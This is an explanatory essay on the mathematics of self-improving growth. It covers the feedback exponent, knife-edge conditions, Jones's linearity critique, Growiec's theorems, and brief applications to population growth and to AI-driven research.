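# Why steady exponential growth is a knife-edge case in models of self-improvement

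## The feedback exponent and the three kinds of growth

In a self-improving process, the current level affects the speed of further improvement. Knowledge is the standard example, since researchers use old discoveries to make new ones, and economists have modelled its growth this way for decades. In the simplest model, the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level raised to some power, and long-run behaviour depends almost entirely on whether that power is below one, exactly one or above one. Only a power of exactly one gives steady exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. Economists call a result that holds only at a single value a knife-edge case.

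The growth of a quantity X can mean either its absolute rate of change, dX/dt, which is the amount it gains per year, or its proportional growth rate, g, which is that gain divided by X's current size, or level. A town of 10,000 people that adds 200 a year grows at 2%. If it still adds 200 a year once it has 20,000 people, its absolute rate is unchanged but its proportional growth rate has halved to 1%. When economists say growth is slowing, they usually mean that g is falling, which can happen even while the yearly gains increase.

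### The equation and its solution

The model is a single line:

dX/dt = aX^p

The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent p is the feedback exponent: the net power of X in its own growth equation, after the modeller has substituted for every other variable that depends on X. A level 1% higher brings a rate of change about p% higher. (The letter varies from author to author. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes r.) Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate:

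g = aX^(p − 1)

If p is one, X drops out of the right-hand side and g stays constant. As X rises, g rises if p is above one and falls if p is below one.

To get the whole path over time, Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, a chapter of lecture notes on economic growth, uses a change of variable. Let x stand for X^(1 − p). By the chain rule, dx/dt = (1 − p)X^(−p) · aX^p, and the powers of X cancel, leaving the constant (1 − p)a. So x moves in a straight line. Converting back to X, and choosing units so that X starts at 1 (which makes a equal to the initial growth rate g₀), gives

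X(t) = [1 + (1 − p)g₀t]^(1/(1 − p))

This formula divides by zero at p = 1. But as p approaches 1 from either side, the formula approaches the ordinary exponential e^(g₀t), which also solves the original equation at p = 1.

When the exponent is below one, the bracketed term keeps increasing and X grows like a power of time in the long run. An exponent of zero gives a straight line, and one half gives a quadratic. At 0.999, as Ord tabulates, X grows like the thousandth power of time, which any growing exponential eventually overtakes. In all these cases X grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

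When p is above one, the bracket shrinks to zero at t* = 1/((p − 1)g₀), and X goes to infinity as t approaches t*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the three regimes "fizzling out", "knife-edge" and "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Ten per cent a year, three ways

Suppose X starts at 1 and grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously, and suppose the exponent is 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

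| p | X after 50 years | Growth rate then | X after 100 years | Growth rate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 58 | 6.7% | 1,024 | 5% |
| 1 | 148 | 10% | about 22,000 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 20% | infinite | infinite |

These three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first decade. X first doubles after 7.2, 6.9 and 6.7 years respectively, and after ten years it is 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9.

The doubling times then diverge. At p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, but at p = 0.9, each takes about 7% longer than the one before, so the first ten take a century. Yearly gains in X still rise, from 0.1 in the first year to about 51 by year 100, even though its percentage growth rate has halved by then.

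At p = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take 50 years, the next ten take 25, the ten after that take 12.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 years, just as the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... equals 1.

When the exponent is closer to one, growth takes longer to diverge from an exponential path. At 1.01, the blow-up comes after 1,000 years instead of 100, and after 50 years X is 169, compared with 148 under exponential growth. At 0.99, it is 132. Over half a century, with noisy data, any of the three could look like steady growth. The sharp division between regimes applies to where growth eventually leads if the same equation keeps holding. How soon the difference shows depends on both how far p is from one and how fast X grows.

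### What happens at a singularity

A finite-time singularity is a property of a model's equation: the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a particular time, t*. Ord doubts that anyone who works on such models of AI expects the real quantity to become infinite at t*; they typically expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Exponential models have the same limitation, since populations and epidemics that grow exponentially at first run into crowding or a shortage of new hosts. A model with p above one can still describe real growth better than an exponential does over an enormous range of levels, even if the growth takes only a few years. Something missing from the equation has to take over by t*.

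In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to nearly 2,000 years of human population estimates, and the curve went to infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way, but the curve was serious work. For *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) asked specialists what had gone wrong. One of them, the historian Alan MacEachern, said the curve's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

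Such a forecast can quickly go from good to absurd because the curve is so steep. In the long-run data that the economist Michael Kremer assembled in 1993, as Groth reports, the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to population until recently, which makes p about two. When p is two, each doubling takes half the time that remains before the singularity. A population of 3 billion in 1960, on course to become infinite in late 2026, would reach 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion around 2010 and 24 billion around 2018. The actual figure in November 2026 was a little over 8 billion. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the forecast missed because people chose to have fewer children, and the equation had no term for that.

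Groth describes a breakdown built into Kremer's model, in which better technology raises food output and population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. This requires births to keep pace with output. Output accelerates without limit as t* approaches, but human reproduction cannot, so at some date before t* income per person pulls away from subsistence and the equation no longer applies. The actual acceleration lasted for most of human history and ended as living standards rose and fertility fell.

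### Why "knife-edge"

*Solow's Harrod* (Halsmayer and Hoover, 2013) traces the term "knife-edge" to a founding paper of modern growth theory by the economist Robert Solow (1956). Solow was attacking the earlier Harrod–Domar model, in which steady growth depended on an exact match between the savings ratio, the capital needed per unit of output and the growth of the labour force. If any of these were to "slip ever so slightly", the economy would leave its steady path. He argued that all theories simplify, which is fine as long as their conclusions are not very sensitive to the simplifications, but that if a conclusion depends on one special assumption, that assumption should be realistic.

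The term "knife-edge" first described a balance among several magnitudes, but it now applies to any parameter that must take one exact value, and p = 1 is the standard example. Ord states the usual inference that if p could be any number, it is vanishingly unlikely to be exactly one. This treats p as though it were drawn at random from a continuous range, which is a substantive assumption about where the exponent comes from. The inference also applies widely, because every model of steady growth contains an exactly linear equation, as Jones (2004) argues in *Growth and Ideas*.

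### Where the exponent comes from

In most applications nobody measures p directly. Economists build it up from an equation for research, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. L is the research input, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets their productivity.

The idea exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery when the research input is held fixed. Jones describes φ as the net result of two opposing effects. Past discoveries give today's researchers better tools, which raises φ. But people also tend to find the obvious ideas first, which leaves harder ones to find and lowers φ. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel, and a fixed team produces the same number of new ideas every year regardless of how much is already known.

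The duplication parameter λ is the exponent on research input. If twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year, λ is one. If some of them work toward the same discovery at the same time, λ is lower. When λ is one half, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 41%.

Many authors replace φ with β = 1 − φ, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The reason for the change of letter is clearer after dividing the equation by A:

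growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

With β above zero, a fixed research effort produces a smaller and smaller percentage improvement as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI, where researchers have already made easy gains that they can't repeat, such as removing duplicated text from training data. β and φ can both be above zero, in which case a field can produce more new ideas per researcher each year while its percentage growth declines.

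If L is constant, φ and p are the same number. If L depends on A, they come apart. Suppose research input rises with technology as L = cA^m, for some constants c and m. Substituting into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δc^λ A^(φ + λm)

and so p = φ + λm. The first term is the direct effect of knowledge on discovery, and the second is the indirect effect, in which knowledge brings in more research input and the extra input brings in more knowledge.

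The indirect part can raise p from below one to above one. For example, if φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, then p is 0.5 with a fixed number of researchers, and growth slows. If the number of researchers instead rises in proportion to A, then m is one, p is 1.25, and growth keeps accelerating. With these values of φ and λ, p is exactly one only if m is two thirds.

Kremer's population model has this structure. Better techniques feed more people, and more people have more ideas. In the version that Groth solves, λ is one and m depends on how much knowledge raises output and how much crowding on fixed land lowers it. Even if knowledge did not directly help further discovery (φ = 0), p could exceed one if population responded strongly enough. Kremer's evidence suggests that p was above one, because the growth rate of world population could not have risen as it did over the million years before the industrial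 revolution if p were one or less, but it is much weaker evidence about φ alone.

The model is even simpler if AI systems running on a fixed stock of computing hardware, C, do all the research. Let A be the amount of research work each unit of hardware yields. Then L = CA, so m = 1, and Ord obtains p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ > β and slows if λ < β.

This matters for AI that does AI research because improvements in AI add to the research input as well as to the stock of results. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report that their models speed up their own research. If the net exponent of that loop is not one, the growth rate of progress driven by the loop alone should rise or fall, and a constant rate would need some further explanation.

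## Jones's case that every model of steady growth hides a linear equation

Growth economists have argued about this exponent since the 1960s, because income per person in the United States has risen at close to a constant percentage rate for well over a century. Modellers reproduced that record by assuming an exponent of one. Critics objected that the modellers gave no reason for this assumption, and economists now call that objection the linearity critique.

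### The objection before Jones

The economist Marvin Frankel built one of the clearest early examples in 1962. In his model, now called the AK model, output is proportional to capital, the machines, buildings and other equipment that people produce and then use to produce more. The equation is Y = AK, where A is constant. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, and nothing wears out, capital and output both grow at the rate sA forever. A country that doubled its saving rate would permanently double its growth rate. In Solow's 1956 model, by contrast, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so higher saving leaves income higher but speeds up its growth only for a time.

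The AK result fails if output is even slightly less than proportional to capital. Jones cites Joseph Stiglitz (1990) and Edmund Cannon (2000), who gave this kind of fragility as one reason self-sustaining growth models did not catch on in the 1960s, although several people had built them.

Paul Romer and Robert Lucas revived the approach in the 1980s, and the new models often widened "capital" to include skills and knowledge. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) revived the old objection too, and added a point he had not seen anyone acknowledge. Lucas had pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth. Solow showed that slightly increasing returns have an equally drastic effect in the opposite direction.

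Suppose output is K^1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from proportionality that might be too small to detect. Suppose also that a country invests a tenth of its output each year and starts with capital equal to one year's output. Its capital initially grows at 10% a year, and the formula for the date of the singularity gives 1/(0.05 × 0.1), or 200 years. (If capital started at three years' output, it would be 600.) Solow anticipated the reply that the singularity might be a million years away, too far off to matter. That would require an exponent of about 1.00001, which no one could distinguish from one. He concluded that you would "have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect exactly constant returns, unless someone found a reason why returns had to be exactly constant.

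Solow had a similar complaint about models of research. Spending more on research permanently raises the growth rate if each innovation raises productivity by a given percentage (φ = 1 in the idea production function), but not if each innovation adds a fixed amount (φ = 0). Solow said he did not know which assumption was better, but that adopting the more powerful one amounted to assuming the more powerful conclusion.

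### Where the linear equation sits

Solow's model has the same weakness. Capital alone cannot sustain growth in it, so the modeller adds a technology level that rises at a fixed percentage rate, dA/dt = gA. That equation is exactly linear, and nothing in the model explains it. Jones therefore widened the critique to cover every model of sustained exponential growth, including the older ones that critics of the newer models preferred. He sorts the models, as Romer suggested in 1995, by which quantity X follows the equation dX/dt = (something) × X, and by what goes in the bracket.

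| Model | Quantity that grows | What the linear equation means |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, 1956, with technical progress | Technology | Technology improves by a fixed percentage each year, for reasons outside the model |
| AK models: Frankel, 1962; Rebelo, 1991 | Capital | Twice the capital produces twice the output, and so twice the investment |
| Lucas, 1988 | Human capital (skills) | Someone twice as skilled gains twice as much skill from an hour's study |
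| Romer, 1990; Aghion and Howitt, 1992; Grossman and Helpman, 1991 | Ideas | With twice as many ideas to draw on, the same researchers add twice as much |
| Jones | Population | Twice as many people have twice as many children |

Jones notes that a model with several growing quantities can conceal its linear equation. Suppose physical capital K and human capital H each increase every year by an amount proportional to K^(1/3)H^(2/3). Neither equation looks linear in its own variable. Doubling K alone, for example, raises its yearly increase by only 26%. But the two exponents sum to exactly one, so doubling K and H together doubles both increases, and the pair can grow exponentially. If the exponents summed to 0.99, growth would slow. A model can also start far from linear and approach linearity only as its quantities become large, because steady long-run growth does not restrict the early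 years.

### The doubling test

In *Population and Ideas*, Jones (1998) holds linearity to the standard that Solow set for special assumptions in 1956, and asks for an intuitive and compelling justification. He later turned this demand into a thought experiment. He holds people's decisions fixed, such as how much they save, how long they study and how many children they have. He then doubles the quantity that is supposed to drive growth and asks whether its yearly change also doubles.

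With a fixed saving rate, investment is a constant share of output, so the equation for capital is linear only if doubling capital doubles output, but it appears not to. If firms' investments have no side effects on one another, economists can estimate the exponent on capital from its share of national income, which is about one third, so doubling capital raises output by about 26%. Some economists raise the exponent by counting skills as capital. Jones thinks this is a mistake because skills and capital differ in many ways, and even then the exponent stays below one. The modeller has to make up the difference by assuming that one firm's investment makes other firms more productive, and these spillovers have to be large and exactly the right size.

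Lucas's model fares little better. If someone lived forever and studied for ten hours a week, Jones suggests, a natural starting assumption is that those hours would add the same amount of skill whether the student was a novice or an expert, which would make the exponent zero. Each additional year of schooling raises wages by a roughly constant percentage, but this need not mean the exponent is one. The economists Mark Bils and Peter Klenow proposed an equation in 2000 that attributes the pattern to the time spent studying and leaves the effect of existing skill as a separate unknown. Lucas's model also fits the historical record poorly. It makes growth proportional to investment in human capital, yet growth did not speed up to match the large rise in the time Americans spent in education over the twentieth century. A large fall in on-the-job training could explain this, but Jones sees little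 evidence of one.

For ideas, the test depends directly on the value of φ. Two opposing effects determine φ, so Jones can see a case for a negative value, zero or a moderately positive value. He finds little in intuition or evidence to single out φ = 1.

### Eight times the researchers

The idea-based models also make a prediction that Jones could check. If φ is one, the idea production function gives a growth rate of δL^λ, which does not depend on the stock of ideas. An increase in the number of researchers should therefore permanently raise the growth rate.

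US income per person grew by an average of about 1.8% a year from 1870 onwards. A trend line fitted to the years 1870 to 1929 and extended forward comes very close to the actual level of income several decades later, despite the Depression and the Second World War. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold, because employment grew and a larger share of workers went into research. Jones counts several countries because ideas cross borders. With λ = 1, growth should have risen eightfold too, from 1.8% to over 14% a year. Even if duplication reduced λ to one half, growth should have passed 5%. In fact, it averaged 2.2% in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970.

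Jones writes that nothing in the evidence necessarily rules out φ = 0.95, and that an economy with that value cannot differ much from one with φ = 1. The second point makes the first seem too generous to 0.95. If λ is one and income rises in step with ideas, φ = 0.95 still implies that growth should have risen about sevenfold between 1950 and 1993, so the figures are almost as strong evidence against it as against φ = 1. Defending either value requires arguing that λ is very small, or that the headcount greatly overstates the growth of effective research.

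One such argument is that the share of the economy devoted to research matters more than the number of researchers. Most of the increase in total American research spending as a share of output came before 1960, which fits steady growth better. Jones replies that an upward trend reappears once defence and space research are removed, and that most other large rich economies also show substantial upward trends. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, cites Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007) and Jakob Madsen (2008) as evidence that the linear equation may more plausibly lie in knowledge production than in population. The models that Ha, Howitt and Madsen favour spread research across a growing range of products, so an increase in the total number of researchers need not speed up growth. Jones had argued in 1999, however, that such models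 need a second exact condition in addition to φ = 1.

### Why Jones chose population

Jones's own candidate, population growth, does well on the doubling test. If each person's chances of having a child and of dying stay the same, doubling the population doubles both births and deaths. As Jones puts it, "people reproduce in proportion to their number". This gives dN/dt = (b − d)N, where N is population, b is the birth rate and d is the death rate.

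A larger population does not by itself make each person richer, so Jones also relies on the fact that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A firm can double its output of computer chips by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without inventing the chip again. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and a larger population has more people to find them.

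These two ingredients produce steady growth even when φ is well below one. If research input grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/(1 − φ). At that rate, the growth in research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of discovery. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, ideas grow at 2% a year. If φ is 0.6 instead, they grow at a steady 2.5%. φ can take any value below one because the exponent that must equal exactly one is now in the population equation.

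Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had each already derived growth driven by population in the 1960s. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result", but Phelps soon came to believe it. In 1968 Phelps wrote that he would refuse to rerun history with half as many people, chosen at random, for fear of losing Mozart.

Jones calls population the least objectionable place for a linear equation, for two reasons. First, observed population growth is enough to produce sustained exponential growth in an idea-based model without any other linear equation. Second, proportional reproduction is at least a sensible first guess, which he thinks the alternatives are not.

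His first reason concerns the growth the model can sustain in the long run, whereas most recorded American growth came from other sources. Jones estimates that population growth in idea-producing countries accounts for only about 20% of US growth since the war. The other 80% came, in roughly equal parts, from rising education and from the rising share of workers in research. Both rose smoothly enough to keep growth roughly constant, but neither can rise forever. The share of workers in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. A later review by Jones makes the same point about the past 75 years. The near-constant growth rate that a linear equation was supposed to explain may therefore have been mostly a long and unusually smooth transition.

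### Solow's doubt and the choice to have children

Solow objected to the second reason in 2003, in a passage that Growiec quotes. He thought birth rates probably do depend on population size, since fertility in rich societies is a social matter. He also noted that environmental and social pressures lead to logistic curves, which rise quickly at first and then level off. Growiec adds that logistic equations best describe animal species living in isolation, and questions whether people are much different.

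This objection shows a limit of the doubling test, which holds individual behaviour fixed, whereas the long-run path depends on the feedback exponent after behaviour has responded. Suppose that b − d, the gap between birth and death rates, narrows by about 0.1% whenever population rises by 1%. Reproduction would still pass the test, because with birth and death rates fixed, twice as many people have twice as many children. But the feedback exponent for population would be 0.9, and its growth rate would fall.

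The linearity of the equation also doesn't determine whether the birth rate b exceeds the death rate d. Jones acknowledges this, and in a 2001 model he assumed that population growth would eventually fall to zero. In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), he considers a shrinking population. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to replace the population. If that happens everywhere, the equation dN/dt = (b − d)N can remain linear while population shrinks exponentially, and in standard models living standards then stagnate as the population vanishes.

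Models that explain the birth rate by letting parents choose it tend to bring back the problem that Jones set out to solve. Growiec (2006), in *Fertility Choice and Semi-Endogenous Growth*, accepts that the linear population equation is natural in a way that its rivals are not. But he points out that several models of chosen fertility, including one by Jones, produce long-run growth only if people's intertemporal elasticity of substitution equals exactly one. This elasticity measures how readily people postpone consumption when waiting pays better.

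The elasticity must have an exact value because raising children takes time. As wages rise, parents give up more income for each child, but each dollar also matters less to them. At an elasticity of one, the two effects cancel, and parents choose the same number of children as they get richer. At any other value, the birth rate rises or falls as incomes grow, and population growth changes with it. So the population equation is linear for a given birth rate, but keeping the birth rate constant requires another exact assumption.

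In Growiec's alternative model, a family's well-being depends on the number of its members multiplied by a function of how well each one lives. Fertility then settles at a constant level without the exact condition. But the model requires well-being per person to be positive at all times. With the utility functions economists use most often, this requires an elasticity above one, whereas many empirical studies put it below one. The model also ignores the Earth's finite size. Growiec later proved that any model built to deliver steady growth still contains some exact condition.

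### What to do with a knife-edge

Jones treats this critique as a guide to research, not as a reason to discard growth models. He thinks anyone who proposes an engine of growth should look for an economic reason, or for evidence, that its equation is close to linear. Economists could instead stop requiring models to produce steady growth, but he doubts that this would help, because a model would still have to match more than a century of nearly steady growth in the United States and would probably need a nearly linear equation to do it. In his 1998 paper, he interprets the whole literature on self-sustaining growth as a search for the right linear equation.

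The shift here from "exactly" to "close to" matters. Growiec observes that no statistical test, on any data, will reject an exponent near enough to one. For the same reason, measurement can only give a range of values around one and cannot show that the exponent is exactly one. An economic argument might do better, since proportional reproduction at fixed birth and death rates is a reason to expect an exponent of exactly one.

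In *Growth Economics*, an online list of his papers, Temple summarises his 2003 case for worrying less about the exact value. He thinks growth theory's traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes is often misguided, and that it leads economists to pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions and sometimes to adopt models that are not wholly sensible. In practice, this means economists should not dismiss a model merely because its behaviour in the infinite future depends on an exact parameter value.

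The arithmetic supports him when growth is slow. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year reaches 6.7 after a century if its feedback exponent is 0.95, 7.4 if it is 1, and 8.2 if it is 1.05. An economist forecasting the next few decades can therefore use the exponential model with little risk of error from this source. If the initial growth rate is 20% a year, though, the same gap appears within ten years.

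## Growiec's proofs that steady growth always needs a special condition

Jones examined existing growth models and found a linear equation in each, but someone could still have built a new model without one. Growiec (2007) ruled that out in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* with a theorem covering every model of steady exponential growth. In 2010 he extended the result to any growth pattern that a modeller fixes in advance. This made the theorem more powerful but harder to use as an argument against steady growth in particular.

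Economists had long known about particular cases. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that a model like Solow's gives steady growth only if technology acts as though it multiplied the number of workers, or if the production function has the specific Cobb–Douglas form. Chol-Won Li (2000) and Thomas Christiaans (2004) found exact conditions linking the parameters of several equations.

### A line in a plane

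In a model with two parameters, each pair of values corresponds to a point on a plane. If the model behaves as required whenever the parameters sum to less than one, the qualifying points fill a region. Each of these points is the center of a small disc that lies inside the region, so the model still behaves as required after a small enough change in either parameter. If the parameters must instead sum to exactly one, the qualifying points form a line. No disc, however small, fits inside a line, so mathematicians say that the line has an empty interior.

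Growiec defines a knife-edge condition as one whose qualifying parameter values have an empty interior in the space of all possible values. The simplest example is p = 1, a single point on the line of possible exponents. Growiec's *Warunki zrównoważonego wzrostu gospodarczego* ("Conditions for balanced economic growth", in Polish) extends this to n parameters, where a linear equation defines a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions that has no thickness in the remaining direction.

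Whether a set has an interior depends on what counts as the space of all possible values. If a modeller has already excluded every point off the line, the line is the whole space, and a stretch of it has an interior.

### The theorem for steady growth

On a balanced growth path, every variable grows at a constant rate. The theorem comes from asking how growth rates can stay constant while the levels that determine them keep changing.

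In a model with one variable, X, a 1% rise in X changes its growth rate by about (p − 1)%. While X grows, the rate can therefore stay constant only if p is one.

With two variables, a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose that

dX/dt = aX^p Y^q
dY/dt = bX^r Y^s

Here q measures how strongly Y contributes to the growth of X, and r measures the reverse. Dividing each equation by its own variable gives the two growth rates:

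g_X = aX^(p − 1) Y^q
g_Y = bX^r Y^(s − 1)

For g_X to stay constant, the effect of rising X and the effect of rising Y must cancel, and the same goes for g_Y:

(p − 1)g_X + q·g_Y = 0
r·g_X + (s − 1)g_Y = 0

The first line requires X to grow q/(1 − p) times as fast as Y. The second requires it to grow (1 − s)/r times as fast. Both can be true only if the two ratios agree, which means that

(1 − p)(1 − s) = qr

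The condition is one equation in four exponents, so the combinations that satisfy it form a surface with no thickness. The pair of equations in the last section, where physical and human capital both increase in proportion to K^(1/3)H^(2/3), satisfies it because both sides equal 2/9. The exponents in each of those equations sum to one, but the condition doesn't require this. With p = 0.5, q = 0.25, r = 1 and s = 0.5, they sum to 0.75 in the first equation and 1.5 in the second, yet both sides of the condition equal 0.25, and X can grow steadily at half the rate of Y. If q rises to 0.26, the mutual support outweighs the drag and growth accelerates. If q falls to 0.24, growth slows.

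The general theorem uses the same calculation. The numbers p − 1, q, r and s − 1 form a matrix of derivatives, in which each entry gives the percentage change in one growth rate when one level rises by 1%. For growth to be steady, multiplying this matrix by the list of growth rates must give zero in every row. If any growth rate is non-zero, the matrix must therefore be singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. An arbitrarily small change to the matrix can make the determinant non-zero. In models that are not built from power laws, the entries vary with the levels, and the determinant must stay zero along the whole path. Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, also notes that when a model has several such variables, the familiar linear equation is generally replaced by the condition that a determinant is zero.

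The exact condition in Jones's population model is easy to miss because it is in the population equation. The model's variables are ideas and people, and the number of people follows dN/dt = nN. The population growth rate depends on neither variable, so its row of the matrix contains only zeros and the determinant is zero for any values of φ and λ. The model therefore looks robust if only φ and λ are varied. If the exponent on N were 0.99 instead of one, the determinant would be zero only if φ were exactly one, which is the assumption Jones was trying to avoid.

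A modeller might hope to escape by writing an equation for the acceleration of X, such as

d²X/dt² = aX^p (dX/dt)^q

But one can treat the speed dX/dt as a second variable, V. The model then consists of two first-order equations, dX/dt = V and dV/dt = aX^p V^q, and the two-variable condition reduces to p + q = 1. An equation for a higher derivative needs more variables but leads to the same kind of condition.

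Nor does it help to let time move in steps. In such a model this year's levels determine next year's levels. If every variable is to grow at 2% a year, then raising all of this year's levels by 2% must raise all of next year's levels by 2% as well. A function that always passes its inputs' scaling on to its output unchanged is homogeneous of degree one. With a single variable and the rule that next year's X equals aX^p, that again means p = 1. At degree 1.01, each year's growth factor would be slightly larger than the last, and at 0.99 slightly smaller. (If the variables grow at different rates, each has its own scaling factor, but the requirement is just as exact.)

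### Regular growth

If exponential growth always needs an exact condition, economists could stop requiring growth to be exponential. In *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2006) proposed a wider category called regular growth, in which the growth rate declines at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself. For example, a 4% growth rate might shrink by a fiftieth each year, and once it had fallen to 2%, it would shrink by only a hundredth each year.

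The damping coefficient is the ratio between the two rates, which is one half in this example. Solving the definition gives the power-law equation dX/dt = aX^p, with a damping coefficient of 1 − p, so regular growth covers the cases where p is at most one. It ranges from exponential growth, when the coefficient is zero, towards complete stagnation as the coefficient tends to infinity.

They wanted the category because population growth will probably end. In Jones's model the long-run growth rate then falls to zero, but a fixed number of researchers would still expand the stock of ideas without limit at any φ below one. The economist Alwyn Young was therefore wrong to write in 1998 that development in such a case "grinds to a halt".

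Groth and his co-authors also fitted the formula to incomes per head in rich countries after the Second World War. They estimated damping coefficients ranging from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, where growth started at 2.3% in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, where it started at 12.4%. Their formula implies that fifty years later British growth would be 1.9% and German growth 1.3%. The fit was very good, but a country recovering from a war would also slow down if it were moving towards exponential growth. In a later version, *When economic growth is less than exponential* (2009), Groth, Koch and Steger added that they were not claiming the formula described the data better than such a transition would.

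In 2006, Groth and colleagues listed as the first advantage of regular growth that it lets researchers "get rid of the largely arbitrary knife-edge restriction". Their own main example, in which a planner divides a constant population between research and production, casts doubt on this. If the planner discounts the future at a constant rate, however small, research eventually stops and consumption stagnates. Regular growth appears only if the discount rate is exactly zero. They admit that this is a special case but defend it on ethical grounds, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

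Jones asked them whether regular growth could also occur with a positive discount rate, and suggested that they look at learning by doing. They found that it could, because people who improve their methods simply by working go on learning however impatient they are. In a further example, where firms learn from investment, output keeps rising at a falling rate if they learn from all the equipment they install, including replacements, but growth stops if they learn only from additions to their stock of equipment.

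### Any pattern fixed in advance

Growiec replied in 2010 that assuming regular growth replaces one exact condition with another. His first theorem covers any sufficiently smooth pattern that the modeller chooses beforehand. A model that produces the chosen path can be written as equations that hold at every moment along that path. If a tiny constant is added to one of the equations, the path no longer satisfies it at any moment. Models arbitrarily close to the original therefore fail to produce the path, so the set of models that do produce it has an empty interior.

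The argument does not depend on the shape of the path, so it also applies to regular growth, faster-than-exponential growth, and logistic growth, which levels off below a ceiling. A logistic path can be transformed into an exponential one. If X follows a logistic path with ceiling B, the ratio of X to the remaining room, X/(B − X), grows at a constant rate. The logistic case is surprising because biologists often treat the logistic curve as the realistic alternative to the exponential. Regular growth can be transformed in a similar way, since X^(1 − p) rises in a straight line and exp(X^(1 − p)) therefore grows at a constant rate. In both cases, an exact condition on the transformed path is also an exact condition on the original one.

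Adding parameters does not remove the need for a special condition either. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate. Regular growth lets the growth rate fall, but only at a rate proportional to its current value. Growiec relaxes this requirement too, by making the rate of decline proportional to some power of the growth rate. The resulting family is wider and includes regular growth as the case where the power is one, but the new proportionality must also hold exactly. X grows without limit if the power is one or more, and approaches a ceiling if it is less.

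In their 2009 version, Groth and colleagues accepted the point and credited Growiec's comments. The first advantage they now listed for regular growth was that it reduces the number of problematic restrictions. This is a real advantage, because a model is better with one questionable exact assumption than with three.

The first theorem has a limited meaning, though, because its standard of success is so strict. Take exponential growth at 10% from a level of 1, and add 0.001 to the equation:

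dX/dt = 0.1X + 0.001

The growth rate now starts at 10.1% and falls gradually toward 10% as X rises. Growth is no longer exactly exponential, which is all the theorem requires, but a forecast of steady 10% growth would still be nearly right. The theorem shows that some small change will stop growth from being exactly exponential. That change may or may not affect long-run growth.

### Tipping a model over

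Growiec proves a theorem about bifurcations, which are points at which a small change in a parameter produces a different kind of behaviour. Any model in which some variable grows without limit, but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, belongs to a family of models that differ in one parameter. When the parameter is zero, the result is the original model. When it is positive, however small, the variable becomes infinite in finite time, and when it is negative, every variable stays bounded.

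One way to build such a family is to add a multiple of X². With 10% growth from a level of 1 and a multiple of one millionth, the results are:

| Term added to dX/dt = 0.1X | X after 50 years | X after 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.000001X² | 148.2 | 18,050 | levels off at 100,000 |
| none | 148.4 | 22,030 | grows at 10% forever |
| +0.000001X² | 148.6 | 28,250 | infinite after 115 years |

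The three paths differ by only about 0.3% after 50 years, but they diverge widely after 200. The negative version is the logistic equation.

Growth that is slower than exponential is just as sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose dX/dt = 0.1√X. X then rises without limit while its growth rate falls towards zero. If X also wears out at 1% a year, it levels off at 100. If it instead gains an extra 1% a year, its growth becomes exponential in the long run, at 1% a year. Growiec uses an example of this form to show that regular growth also has a bifurcation.

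Only the coefficient of the added term is "arbitrarily small". In the table, the added term starts at one hundred-thousandth of the main term, but it grows with the square of X and is as large as the main term once X reaches 100,000. In the first theorem, the distance between two models is their largest difference at any level, and by that measure these two models are infinitely far apart. So the bifurcation theorem is best read as a warning about forecasts that extend an equation far beyond the levels at which anyone has tested it, because a term too small to detect today can dominate later.

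This also explains why the theorem excludes models that are already bounded. A quantity that levels off at 100 never reaches the levels at which a tiny X² term would matter, so its ceiling shifts only slightly and the forecast barely changes. Accelerating growth does reach those levels. With p = 1.1, subtracting 0.000001X² turns a singularity after 100 years into a ceiling of about 360,000.

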